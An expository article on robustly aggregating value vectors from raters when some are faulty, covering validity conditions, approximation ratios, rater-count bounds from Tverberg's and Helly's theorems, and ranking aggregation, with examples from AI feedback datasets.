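# Combining value vectors from many raters when some of them are faulty

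## Value vectors, faulty raters and why the average fails

A value vector is a list of numbers that records how much each of several values matters to someone, or how good something is in each of several respects. A person who divides one unit of weight among honesty, kindness and freedom has written a value vector with three entries. Public bodies and AI developers often need to combine many such lists into one. A city may want a single statement of its residents' priorities, and a company may want one set of scores for training an AI system. The usual method is to take the average, but this works badly when some of the lists are wrong and nobody knows which. Researchers in distributed computing, robust statistics and voting theory have each studied versions of this problem, and many of the known results are theorems.

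A *rater*, in what follows, is any person, organisation or AI model that reports a value vector.

### Where the numbers come from

Value vectors can come from surveys. In *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, Trevorrow and Ajmeri took their weights from the 2016 round of the European Social Survey, which has at least 1,500 respondents per country (fewer in the smallest countries). They used two questions, how important it is to follow traditions and how important it is to have a good time, and averaged the answers by country. Austria's weights were 0.35 for tradition and 0.65 for hedonism, and Switzerland's were 0.54 and 0.46. Each country then counts as one rater with a vector of two numbers.

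*Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) describes how a government could use such weights in participatory budgeting, where residents propose projects and vote on how to spend a fixed sum. In Paris, 137,622 people voted in 2023, about 6.5% of residents, and low turnout tends to favour the wealthy. A government could use a value vector for the whole population to correct the result for residents who didn't vote. To build that vector, someone must choose the relevant values, estimate each person's weights, and then combine them. Faulty raters distort the result when the weights are combined, though the fault often arises when the weights are estimated.

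Attribute scores for AI answers are a second source. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 people in the United States score answers, most of them written by language models, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three raters scored each answer, each giving five numbers from 0 to 4. Written guidelines define the attributes. In the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a coherent answer contradicts neither itself nor the earlier conversation, and raters must justify their helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words.

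In the third source, value vectors are inferred from people's choices rather than reported directly. Visitors to the Moral Machine website choose between two outcomes of an accident involving a self-driving car with failed brakes. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) described each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of victims and whether they were crossing legally. They fitted a weight for each feature to each visitor's choices, then took the plain mean of the weights across 1,303,778 people. The average visitor had made about 14 choices, which is little evidence for estimating 23 weights. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) still uses this approach, representing each country in the Moral Machine data by a learned list of 24 weights.

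### The honest average

Let n be the number of raters, d the number of values on each list, and f the largest number of raters that may be faulty. A faulty rater's report may be anything. The combiner (the person or program that merges the lists) has to assume a value for f beforehand, because nobody can count the faulty raters from the reports.

Take four raters who each divide one unit of weight among honesty, kindness and freedom, in that order, so that n = 4 and d = 3. Three of them are honest and each favours a different value:

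- (2/3, 1/6, 1/6)
- (1/6, 2/3, 1/6)
- (1/6, 1/6, 2/3)

The fourth is faulty, so f = 1. The mean of the three honest reports, the *honest average*, is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). This is the result we want, but the combiner cannot compute it because it isn't told which report to leave out.

Two geometric ideas help in judging what happens in this four-rater example. The *straight-line distance* between two vectors is the square root of the sum of their squared differences on each value. Each honest report is 0.41 from the honest average. The *convex hull* of a set of vectors contains all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to one. For two vectors it is the line segment between them, and for the three honest reports it is a triangle with one report at each corner. Every point in the triangle is a possible compromise between the honest raters. The vector (1, 0, 0) lies outside it,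 because every honest rater gives kindness and freedom at least 1/6 each, and so does any weighted average of their reports.

Harm from faulty raters can then be measured as the distance between the combined vector and the honest average. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) takes the same approach to Community Notes, the system in which users of a social network rate explanatory notes on posts. A note has no true score that both political camps would accept, so the paper measures harm as the squared difference between the estimate under attack and the estimate from honest raters alone.

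The honest average is a baseline for measuring the damage faulty raters do, but it may not be a fair compromise among the honest raters. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual ways of training AI on human feedback treat raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. In the four-rater example, no honest rater is mistaken, yet none of them holds the view their average represents, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

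Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined the averaging step that Noothigattu and colleagues used. Their model has two groups, and everyone in a group has the same vector. Even when everyone is truthful, the minority wins a smaller share of the decisions on which the groups disagree than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the two vectors point further apart. By their formulas, a minority of 25% whose vector is at right angles to the majority's wins about 20% of these disputes, and about 9% if the angle is 150 degrees.

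### Careless, malicious and strategic raters

Some raters give wrong reports without meaning to, because they hurried, misread the instructions or had a software fault. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that Moral Machine users may be poorly informed or may not think for long, and they expect much of this noise to cancel out in the mean. That is reasonable for errors that scatter evenly in all directions, but errors in the same direction don't cancel. If 10% of raters share a mistake, the mean moves by a tenth of that mistake, however many raters there are.

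In simulations from *STABLEVAL* (2026), majority voting became less accurate and less stable when some raters were consistently strict or consistently lenient. Its error rose sharply when up to 40% of raters were adversarial, yet every method tested kept a ranking accuracy above 98.8%. Faulty raters can therefore distort the scores without changing the ranking much. This is of limited help with value vectors, because people usually want to know the sizes of the numbers.

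Cleaning the data by hand is possible, but it takes work and discards many ratings. In the first round of HelpSteer2, agreement between raters on helpfulness was 0.465, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Wang and colleagues and their contractor clarified the instructions, removed raters they considered untrusted or who regularly disagreed with others, and dropped the answers with the widest disagreements. This raised agreement to 0.791 but discarded about half of all annotations. The team recognised that raters also differ by taste, so some of the discarded scores may have been sincere.

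A malicious rater wants the result to be wrong or to serve some outside purpose, and may work with others. Hoang (2020), in *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment*, expects people to have great incentives to bias or poison the data behind any widely influential algorithm, such as a video recommender.

A strategic rater has real preferences but misreports them to pull the result closer to what they want. Trevorrow and Ajmeri give the example of a survey respondent who realises they are in the minority and claims to be more egalitarian than they are, so that the combination method will give their values more weight. They assume in their experiments that no respondent did this. Strategic raters differ from saboteurs in that a well-chosen rule can sometimes remove their reason to lie.

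### Assuming the worst

Most of the theory uses the *Byzantine* model, a term from distributed computing, which makes no assumption about why a report is wrong. Two 2017 papers apply it to training a model on many computers. Each machine, which is mathematically a rater, proposes a vector of changes, and a central server merges the proposals. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* defines a Byzantine machine as one that behaves arbitrarily badly and has complete knowledge of the system. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, specifies that faulty machines know the combination rule and the vectors the others have proposed, and that they can collaborate.

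A guarantee under this model has the form "whatever the f faulty raters send, the result stays within a certain bound". It holds whether a faulty vector comes from a typing error, sabotage or calculated exaggeration, as long as no more than f raters are faulty. If every rater distorts their report a little, none of them is honest and the guarantee no longer applies, so strategic behaviour of that kind needs a separate theory.

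Robust rules can also do worse than the plain mean when the faults are mild. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, studied a fault in which some machines hold mislabelled training examples, such as spam marked as "not spam", but otherwise follow the procedure correctly. The error such a machine can introduce is limited. They proved that when the honest machines' data differ enough, the mean has a smaller error bound than leading robust rules, and their experiments, with 10% of machines poisoned, supported this. This is roughly because robust rules discount reports that lie far from the rest, and when honest raters are widely spread, some of those reports are honest. The argument for the mean fails if a faulty machine can introduce unlimited error.

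The four-rater example shows the same drawback. Suppose the fourth rater sincerely reports (1, 0, 0). No rater is faulty, so the average of all four, (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), is correct, and a rule that discounts the fourth report gives a worse answer. The combiner receives the same four lists whether or not the fourth rater is sincere.

### How one rater controls the mean

Blanchard and colleagues proved that, under the Byzantine model, a single faulty rater can make the mean equal any vector U they choose. The rater multiplies U by n, the number of reports, subtracts the sum of everyone else's reports, and sends the result. When the combiner adds up all n reports, the other raters' reports cancel, leaving n times U, and dividing by n gives U.

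In the four-rater example, the honest reports sum to (1, 1, 1). A faulty rater who wants all the weight on honesty reports 4 × (1, 0, 0) − (1, 1, 1) = (3, −1, −1). The mean of the four reports is then (1, 0, 0), which gives no weight to the other two values, even though every honest rater cares about them.

Adding raters does not fix this, because the faulty rater can compensate by sending larger numbers. Unequal weights do not help either. The proof holds for any fixed, nonzero weights, and setting the right weight to zero would require knowing who is faulty. The failure also does not require malice or knowledge of the other reports. A rater who sincerely values only honesty, but enters percentages where the others entered fractions, reports (100, 0, 0) and moves the mean to (25.25, 0.25, 0.25).

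Unlike the average, the *median* limits how far a faulty minority can move the result. For a single value, it is the middle report when the reports are put in order, or the midpoint of the middle two if there is an even number of reports. With the faulty report of 3, the weights on honesty are 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 and 3, and their median is 5/12, compared with 1/6 for the honest raters alone. If the faulty rater sends three million instead of 3, the median is still 5/12. In general, as Blanchard and colleagues note, the median of single numbers stays between the lowest and highest honest report whenever n is greater than 2f.

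Statisticians summarise this difference with the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of faulty raters that can move the result arbitrarily far. For the mean, it is one rater out of n, which is close to zero in a large group. For the median of single numbers, it is about one half. Extending the median to whole lists of numbers is harder, and there is more than one way to do it.

### What range checks achieve

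Rejecting impossible reports limits a faulty rater's influence but doesn't remove it. If every list must be non-negative and sum to one, (3, −1, −1) and (100, 0, 0) are excluded. The report that most favours honesty is then (1, 0, 0), which shifts the mean to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). This mean is 0.20 from the honest average, half the distance between each honest rater and that average. It gives honesty twice the weight of kindness, although the honest raters weight the two equally on average.

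| Fourth rater's report | Passes the check? | Mean of all four | Distance from honest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 0, 0) | No | (25.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 24.92 |
| (3, −1, −1) | No | (1, 0, 0) | 0.82 |
| (1, 0, 0) | Yes | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 0.20 |
| (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | Yes | (5/12, 7/24, 7/24) | 0.10 |

If f of n raters are faulty, the mean lies f/n of the way from the honest average to the average of the faulty reports. Two vectors with non-negative entries that sum to one are at most about 1.41 apart in Euclidean distance, so if 10% of raters are faulty, they can shift the mean by at most about 0.14. A single faulty rater has more effect on a small panel. If three raters score an answer from 0 to 4, two honest scores of 4 and one faulty score of 0 give a mean of 2.67 instead of 4.

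The check may be even weaker when only the direction of the combined vector matters, as when a system uses the vector just to decide which of two options scores higher. Feffer and colleagues required every reported vector to have length one and still found that a majority acting together can turn the average in any direction it chooses.

Range checks therefore bound the harm but do not remove it, and a stricter check would not remove it either. In the last row of the table, the faulty rater copies the first honest rater's list, and the mean still moves by 0.10. No check of that report alone could justify rejecting it, because an honest rater sent the same numbers.

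## What the combined vector should guarantee

Because checks on individual reports cannot remove the harm, researchers state guarantees about the combined vector instead. In distributed computing, such a guarantee is called a *validity condition*. It uses the honest raters' reports to define where the combined vector must lie, no matter what the faulty raters send. *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols* (Cambus and Melnyk, 2023) ranks four common conditions from loosest to strictest: weak, strong, box and convex validity.

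### The four validity conditions

*Weak validity* requires that if no rater is faulty and all raters report the same vector, the result is that vector. It guarantees nothing if even one rater is faulty, so it gives honest raters almost no protection.

*Strong validity* requires that when all the honest raters report the same vector, the result is that vector, whatever the faulty raters send. The condition doesn't apply if the honest raters differ on even one value, such as when one writes 0.34 and the others write 0.33.

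*Box validity* requires the result's weight on each value to lie between the lowest and highest weights that honest raters gave it. In the four-rater example, each weight must lie between 1/6 and 2/3, so the faulty rater cannot push kindness down to zero. If the honest raters all give a value the same weight, the result must give it that weight too, even if they disagree about the other values.

*Convex validity* requires the result to lie in the convex hull of the honest vectors, so it must be a weighted average of them.

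A rule that satisfies one of these conditions also satisfies every looser one. But plausible rules can break box validity even when nobody is faulty. In *Settling the Score*, Elkind, Greger and colleagues (2023) give an example in which two people propose dividing a public budget as (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2). Taking the geometric mean for each item and rescaling the means to sum to one gives (1, 0, 0), although both people wanted 0.8 for the first item.

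In the four-rater example, box and convex validity allow the same results once the weights must sum to one, but in general they differ. Suppose two honest raters report (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for honesty, kindness and freedom. The vector (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) satisfies box validity because each of its weights lies between the two honest ones. But it gives kindness half the weight of freedom, even though both raters put kindness above freedom.

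### Comparisons on which all honest raters agree

That reversal matters because people use value vectors to compare options. Suppose each option has a list of d features, such as how honest, kind and respectful of freedom an answer is. A rater scores the option by multiplying each feature by the weight on that value and adding the results. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) uses this model to study how developers train AI systems on human preferences. A rater prefers option A to option B when the weighted sum of A's features minus B's is positive. Each pair of options therefore defines a plane through the space of value vectors, with the vectors that favour A on one side and those that favour B on the other.

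If every honest vector scores A above B, so does every weighted average of them, because the difference between A's and B's scores is then a weighted average of positive numbers. A result in the honest convex hull therefore agrees with every comparison on which all honest raters agree. In the example with two raters, suppose A has one more unit of kindness than B and one less unit of freedom. Both raters score A higher by 0.1, and so does any mixture of their vectors. The vector (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), which is not such a mixture, scores A lower by 0.2.

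Conversely, if the weights sum to one, any result outside the convex hull of the honest raters' vectors contradicts those raters on some comparison where they all agree.

1. Take a result p outside the hull. The hull is closed, bounded and convex, so a flat plane separates it from p. In other words, there are a list of numbers z and a number c such that the weighted sum z · v is greater than c for every honest vector v, while z · p is less than c.
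2. Subtract c from every entry of z. The entries of v and p sum to one, so this lowers each weighted sum by exactly c. The new list gives a positive total for every honest rater and a negative total for p.
3. Take two options whose features differ by the new list. Every honest rater prefers the first, and p favours the second.

The third step assumes that options can differ in any direction. If only a few options exist, a vector outside the hull may not contradict any rater in practice. The weights must also sum to one, because doubling every weight in a vector can move it outside the hull without changing any of its comparisons.

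Economists have long used this kind of argument. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) applies the separating plane to a version of Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Under that theorem, a group preference that respects unanimity must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, with non-negative weights. *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior* (2022) gives an if-and-only-if result for pooled probability estimates and an approximate version that loosens the unanimity condition.

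Respecting unanimous comparisons is a weak requirement. Halpern and colleagues note that every standard voting rule meets it in the classical setting, where any ranking is a possible outcome. But Ge and colleagues proved that a broad family of methods for fitting a single vector to pooled comparisons, including the usual one for AI feedback, can violate it even when no rater is faulty. These methods fit one vector to all the comparisons at once, so the vector can get a unanimous comparison wrong in order to fit others that affect the total error more. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that reduces the number of such violations.

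Two papers also give reasons to doubt that the combiner should always follow a unanimous panel. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) questions whether agreement means much when people differ in both their tastes and their beliefs about the facts, since they can agree on a choice by coincidence. It therefore looks at choices on which tastes do not differ. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) considers a decision-maker who doubts the expertise of a whole panel and so may reasonably be more pessimistic than any of its members. This second doubt carries less weight for values than for forecasts, because a combiner who overrides every honest rater about what matters needs some authority other than their reports.

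### Measuring distance from the honest average

Convex validity says nothing about where in the hull the result should lie. In the four-rater example, a rule that returned the first honest rater's vector would satisfy it and would still be 0.41 from the honest average. Plain distance is a poor way to compare rules, however, because some sets of reports are harder to combine than others. Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, therefore use a relative measure, which Cambus and Melnyk introduced. It takes three steps:

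1. Form every group of n − f reports and take the average of each group. If exactly f raters are faulty, one of these *candidate averages* is the honest average, but the combiner cannot tell which.
2. Find the smallest ball that contains all the candidate averages. Its centre is the safest guess, because it minimises the largest distance to any candidate.
3. Divide the distance between the rule's result and the honest average by the radius of the ball. The largest value this can take, over all possible sets of reports, is the rule's *approximation ratio*.

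Suppose the fourth rater in the running example reports (1, 0, 0). The four groups of three raters have averages (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), (0.61, 0.28, 0.11), (0.61, 0.11, 0.28) and (0.44, 0.28, 0.28). The smallest ball containing these averages has radius 0.19. The mean of all four reports is 0.20 from the honest average, so its ratio on these reports is about 1.07.

The ratio is informative only together with a validity condition, because a low ratio alone does not make a rule safe. The mean of all the reports is also the mean of the candidate averages, so it always lies inside the ball and its ratio never exceeds 2. If the faulty rater sends (100, 0, 0), the mean moves far from the honest average, but the ball also grows, so the ratio is only about 1.5. Cambus and colleagues saw a related problem when they simulated ten machines training a classifier of handwritten digits. The faulty machines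 reversed the sign of their reports. Approximating the average well did not lead to good training results, because outliers could still do damage.

### What each condition costs in accuracy

Weak and strong validity alone do not limit the ratio. A rule could return the shared vector whenever n − f reports are identical and return all zeros otherwise, which satisfies strong validity when n > 2f. If the honest raters differ slightly and the faulty raters report similar vectors, the ball is tiny, but the rule returns all zeros, which can be far from every report.

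When all n raters send a report, box validity limits the ratio to 2√d × n/f. This follows from an inequality that Cambus and colleagues prove. Their lemma gives a smaller factor, which the inequality does not support. Convex validity must give the same limit under the same assumptions, because every result that satisfies it also satisfies box validity. Cambus and colleagues say that convex validity gives no such limit, but their evidence is an example by Cambus and Melnyk in which the faulty raters send nothing. In that case there is only one candidate average and the radius is zero, so any error makes the ratio infinite under box validity too.

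The table lists these limits alongside the best ratio a well-designed rule can achieve under each condition. The entries come from the proofs because the lower bound for box validity in the 2025 paper's abstract is larger than the one established in its proof.

| Condition | Limit on the ratio of every rule that satisfies it | Best achievable ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Weak validity | None | 1 |
| Strong validity | None | 2 |
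| Box validity | 2√d × n/f if all raters report | At most 2√min(n, d); at least √(½ × min(⌊(n − f)/f⌋, d)) |
| Convex validity | Same as for box validity | At least 2d; at most 2d + 1 |

Cambus and colleagues state the upper bound for convex validity as 2d, which would match the lower bound, but the last line of their proof gives 2d + 1.

Under weak validity, the centre of the ball achieves a ratio of 1, which is the best any rule can do in the worst case. It fails strong validity because faulty raters can move the centre away from a vector that all the honest raters share.

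Under strong validity, the worst-case error can be twice the radius of the candidate averages. Suppose three raters give honesty a weight of 0.2 and a fourth gives it 0.8. If the fourth is faulty, the honest raters agree exactly, so the result must be 0.2. But if one of the other three is faulty instead, the honest average is 0.4 and the error is 0.2, while the radius is only 0.1. A rule that averages the n − f reports lying closest together keeps the error within twice the radius, because its result is itself a candidate average.

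Under box validity, the combiner can drop the f lowest and f highest weights on each value, which leaves a box guaranteed to lie within the honest range. It can also draw the smallest box around the candidate averages. The two boxes overlap whenever n is greater than 2f, and any point in the overlap satisfies box validity. No side of the box around the candidates is longer than the ball's diameter, so its diagonal is at most √d diameters, which gives the bound of 2√d. Cambus and colleagues added the version of the bound with n for cases with more values than raters.

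Convex validity has the worst ratio because a convex hull depends on where the honest raters stand and takes no account of how many stand at each point. The combiner doesn't know who is honest, so the result must lie in the hull of every group of n − f reports. The points that do so form the *safe set*. Cambus and Melnyk showed that this set can shrink to a single point far from most honest raters. A version of their construction with four raters and three values is:

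- (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), from one honest and one faulty rater
- (0.2, 0.41, 0.39), from an honest rater
- (0.2, 0.39, 0.41), from an honest rater

If the faulty rater sent the third vector, the result would have to lie on the line between the first two. If the faulty rater sent the second, the result would have to lie on the line between the first and the third. These lines meet only at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), so convex validity forces that result, although two of the three honest raters give honesty a weight of only 0.2. The honest average is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which is 0.49 from the forced result, and the radius is 0.12. The ratio is about 4, or 2d, where d = 2 because three weights that sum to one leave two free to vary. Box validity would have allowed the honest average.

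The gap widens as the number of values grows. With 1,000 raters, up to 40 of them faulty, and 20 values, the best ratio is between 3.2 and 8.9 under box validity and at least 40 under convex validity. Convex validity also requires more raters as the number of values grows. These ratios are worst cases, and the construction above is unusual. Still, preserving every unanimous comparison may move the result further from the honest average.

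### Combining rankings

Some raters supply a ranking of options instead of numerical weights. *Byzantine Preferential Voting* (Melnyk, Wang and Wattenhofer, 2018) defines *Pareto-validity* for such rankings, which requires the combined ranking to place one option above another whenever all honest raters do. When options have scores of the kind described above, any vector that satisfies convex validity produces a Pareto-valid ranking, but Pareto-validity is harder to achieve when raters supply only rankings.

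The obvious method is to hold a majority vote on each pair of options. Suppose five raters, one of them faulty, rank three values from most to least important:

- Two honest raters: honesty, kindness, freedom
- Two honest raters: freedom, honesty, kindness
- The faulty rater: kindness, freedom, honesty

Honesty beats kindness by 4 votes to 1, kindness beats freedom by 3 to 2, and freedom beats honesty by 3 to 2. This is a Condorcet cycle, so no ranking agrees with all three results. Such cycles can also arise when every rater is honest.

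Melnyk and colleagues warn against repairing a cycle with a standard sorting algorithm such as quicksort, which first compares every item with one chosen item. If the chosen item here is freedom, the algorithm places kindness above it and honesty below it, and never compares honesty with kindness. It then returns the faulty rater's ranking, which reverses the one comparison on which all four honest raters agree.

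Other procedures share this difficulty. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, any rule that settles each pair separately and respects unanimity must always copy one particular rater, who may be faulty.

A better approach is to fix the order of the strongly supported pairs first. If all honest raters agree on the order of a pair, at least n − f rankings contain that order and at most f contradict it. If three such pairs formed a cycle, at least n − 3f rankings would contain all three. This is impossible when n is greater than 3f, because no ranking can contain a cycle. The combiner can therefore fix these pairs and use any reasonable method for the rest. Melnyk and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea and claim that it achieves Pareto-validity for any number of options when n is greater than 3f.

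Their proof rules out only cycles of three pairs, but four options allow a longer cycle. Suppose four raters report the rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Three of the four place A above B, three place B above C, three place C above D, and three place D above A, and a different rater dissents each time. Any of the four may be the faulty rater, so Pareto-validity requires all four comparisons, which no ranking can satisfy. Four raters are therefore too few for four options, even if only one is faulty.

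### Whether the honest average is the right target

The approximation ratio treats the honest raters' average vector as the correct answer. One argument for this is that, under the scoring model, the score this vector gives an option is the average of the honest raters' scores. Choosing the option it scores highest therefore maximises their average satisfaction, provided their scales are comparable.

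Elkind and colleagues give another argument by proving that, with three or more items, averaging is the only rule that meets three requirements: an item must receive a given share if everyone gives it that share, its share may depend only on what people gave to that item, and all people must count equally. Intuitively, when one person moves 0.1 from kindness to freedom, the share for honesty cannot change, so freedom must gain whatever kindness loses. The rule must therefore be linear, and counting everyone equally makes it the plain average. Of the eight rules they compared, averaging is also the only one that always gives groups a proportional say: if a quarter of people give an item at least 0.8, the item receives at least 0.2.

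The average can still be worse for someone than an available alternative, and better for no one. Elkind and colleagues measure a person's dissatisfaction by adding up the absolute differences between the result and that person's proposal. In one of their examples, three people propose (0, 0, 1), (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/2, 0), and the average is (1/6, 1/3, 1/2). Switching to the second person's proposal would make that person more satisfied and leave the other two equally satisfied. This can happen even though the average lies in the convex hull, and so respects every unanimous comparison of weighted scores, because dissatisfaction depends instead on how far the result is from each person's proposal. Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate, which matters most in small groups whose members can predict each other's reports.

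The alternatives to averaging also have drawbacks. Suppose 60 people give all the weight to honesty and 40 give it all to kindness. Averaging returns (0.6, 0.4). Minimising total dissatisfaction returns (1, 0), which gives the minority's value no weight. Minimising the dissatisfaction of the worst-off person returns (0.5, 0.5), and would do so even if the split were 99 to 1. The proportional result seems the most defensible of the three when the task is to divide something. But Feffer and colleagues showed that when a system uses the vector to choose between options, proportional weights do not guarantee the minority a proportional share of the decisions.

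An average also doesn't show how unevenly people fare. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The honest average is 2 for both. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's scores, is higher for the first answer. In a group of two people, it is 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second.

The plain average counts every rater equally, which some people combining the vectors will not want. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages of building an AI system. They want the public to set those weights democratically, for instance through a council that deliberates with expert advice. Any weighted average of the honest raters' vectors lies in their convex hull, so convex validity remains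 a sensible requirement whatever the weights. The limit on faulty raters would need to change, though, because under a weighted average one faulty rater with a tenth of the total weight can do as much damage as a faulty tenth of an equally weighted panel.

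## Staying inside the honest raters' range: how many raters it takes

Convex validity means that the result is a weighted average of the honest raters' vectors. It is possible only with enough raters, and the number needed grows with the number of values. Vaidya and Garg (2013) worked out that number in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*. Hammurabi Mendes and Maurice Herlihy studied the same problem that year in *Multidimensional Approximate Agreement in Byzantine Asynchronous Systems*, and the two pairs later published a joint version. Both papers are about networked computers that must agree on a vector without a central coordinator. The case where a single trusted combiner collects all the reports is simpler, but most of the mathematics is the same.

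### Where the result must lie

Suppose the combiner returns a vector p outside the convex hull of some group of n − f reports. Those n − f raters might be exactly the honest ones, because a faulty rater can send an ordinary vector. In that case the combiner would receive the same reports and still return p, which would violate convex validity. The result must therefore lie in the safe set, the set of points that belong to the convex hull of every group of n − f reports.

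Any point in the safe set satisfies convex validity. At least n − f raters are honest, so at least one of the groups contains only honest raters, and the safe set lies inside that group's hull. Convex validity is possible exactly when the safe set is not empty.

With a single value, the safe set is the range that remains after dropping the f lowest and f highest reports. If five raters report 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 and one may be faulty, the safe set runs from 0.2 to 0.4. At least one point always remains if there are 2f + 1 or more raters. With several values, guaranteeing a safe point takes more than 2f + 1 raters.

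### Why (d + 1)f raters are too few

Suppose three raters, one of them faulty, each give all their weight to a different value: honesty, kindness or freedom. The rater who supports honesty may be the faulty one, and the other two give honesty no weight, so a safe result cannot give it any either. The same is true of kindness and freedom. But the weights must sum to one, so no safe result exists.

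Vaidya and Garg use a similar construction for lists of d numbers that need not sum to one. It starts with d + 1 raters, one of whom may be faulty.

1. The first rater reports 1 for the first value and 0 for the rest, the second reports 1 for the second value and 0 for the rest, and so on for d raters. The last rater reports all zeros.
2. Leave out any one of the first d raters. Everyone who remains gives that rater's value 0, so the result must give it 0 too. This applies to each value in turn, so the result must be all zeros.
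3. Now leave out the last rater. Each remaining list sums to one, and so does every weighted average of them. The result therefore cannot be all zeros.

For larger f, we can place f raters at each of the d + 1 points and leave out one whole cluster at a time. This leads to the same contradiction, so (d + 1)f raters are too few. The number of values matters because each value can have its own small group of supporters, and any one of these groups might be entirely faulty.

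### Why one more rater is enough

The proof that (d + 1)f + 1 raters suffice uses *Tverberg's theorem*, which states that any (d + 1)f + 1 points in d dimensions can be split into f + 1 groups whose convex hulls all share a point.

The theorem is easy to check on a line. Given 2f + 1 numbers, we can pair the lowest with the highest, the second lowest with the second highest, and so on until only the median remains. The median lies between the two numbers in every pair, so the f pairs and the median form f + 1 groups whose ranges all contain the median. On a plane with f = 1, there are four points, and either one lies inside the triangle formed by the other three or the four are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross.

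The shared point is always safe, because leaving out f reports can affect at most f of the f + 1 groups, so at least one group stays complete. The hull of the remaining n − f reports contains that group's hull, and therefore the shared point.

Another proof shows more directly where d + 1 comes from. *Helly's theorem* states that if every d + 1 of a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions share a point, then all the sets share a point. Any d + 1 groups of n − f reports leave out at most (d + 1)f reports between them. If there are (d + 1)f + 1 raters, at least one report belongs to all d + 1 groups, so their convex hulls share that point. By Helly's theorem, the convex hulls of all the groups then share a point.

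### The requirement in numbers

With ten values and up to ten faulty raters, convex validity requires 11 × 10 + 1 = 111 raters. Each extra value raises the requirement by the maximum number of faulty raters. The share of faulty raters must stay below 1/(d + 1), where d is the number of values. This limit is about 9% for ten values and 4.8% for twenty. Statistical error also grows with d, but that is a separate effect.

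In HelpSteer2, raters score each answer on five attributes, so tolerating one faulty rater would take seven raters per answer, and a panel of three could tolerate none. The Moral Machine data has 23 weights for each of 1,303,778 people, so it could tolerate up to 54,324 faulty raters, or about 4.2%.

If the weights sum to one, only d − 1 of them are free to vary, so the requirement drops to df + 1 raters. Ten values and ten faulty raters then require 101 raters instead of 111. For two values, such as tradition and hedonism in the European survey data, the requirement is 2f + 1 raters, so a simple majority of honest raters is enough. The four-rater example has three values and one faulty rater, so its four raters are just enough.

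This saving depends on rejecting malformed reports. Suppose the fourth rater enters percentages and reports (100, 0, 0). The honest reports each sum to one, so the result must too, but any weighted average that gives the fourth report positive weight sums to more than one. A group containing the fourth rater and two honest raters therefore allows only the line segment between the two honest reports. The three such groups allow the three sides of the honest triangle, which have no point in common, so the safe set is empty. If the combiner rejects the malformed report, the three remaining raters are all honest and the whole triangle is safe. Each rejection lowers both n and f by one, so a panel that was large enough before remains large enough.

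Xiang and Vaidya (2018), in *Relaxed Byzantine Vector Consensus*, prove that with one faulty rater, if all the reports, including the faulty one, lie in a lower-dimensional space, only the dimensions of that space count toward the number of raters needed. The combiner can rely on this only if the space is known beforehand, because otherwise a faulty rater can send a report outside it.

### Reaching agreement without a trusted combiner

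When organisations or computers have to settle on a vector among themselves, a faulty participant can send different lists to different recipients, so the honest participants must first agree on what everyone reported. Vaidya and Garg use a procedure called Byzantine broadcast, which gives all honest participants identical copies of every list, so they can apply the same rule to the same safe set. It requires at least 3f + 1 participants, whatever the number of values.

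When each vector has two or more values, the extra condition of at least 3f + 1 raters changes nothing, because (d + 1)f + 1 is already at least that large. The condition matters when there is a single value, since a trusted combiner would then need only 2f + 1 raters. Xiang and Vaidya note that n need not exceed 3f if participants communicate over a reliable broadcast channel, where nobody can send different messages to different people.

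Delays raise the requirement further. If messages can take any length of time, nobody can distinguish a slow participant from a faulty one who has gone silent, so each must proceed after hearing from n − f. Exact agreement is then impossible, so the participants aim for approximate agreement, in which the honest participants' final vectors differ by at most a chosen amount ε on each value. This takes (d + 2)f + 1 participants, because f of the n − f available reports may still be faulty, and n − f must therefore be at least (d + 1)f + 1. A trusted combiner who closes a survey while f answers are missing faces the same requirement.

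Vaidya and Garg show that d + 2 participants are too few when one may be faulty. In their example, d participants each report a vector with 4ε in a different entry and 0 in the rest. The other two report all zeros, and one of them is slow to respond. Every participant except the slow one trusts its own vector but must allow that any other participant could be faulty, so its own vector is the only safe choice. Each therefore keeps its starting vector, and they remain 4ε apart.

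| Setting | Raters required | d = 1, f = 10 | d = 10, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted combiner with all reports | (d + 1)f + 1 | 21 | 111 |
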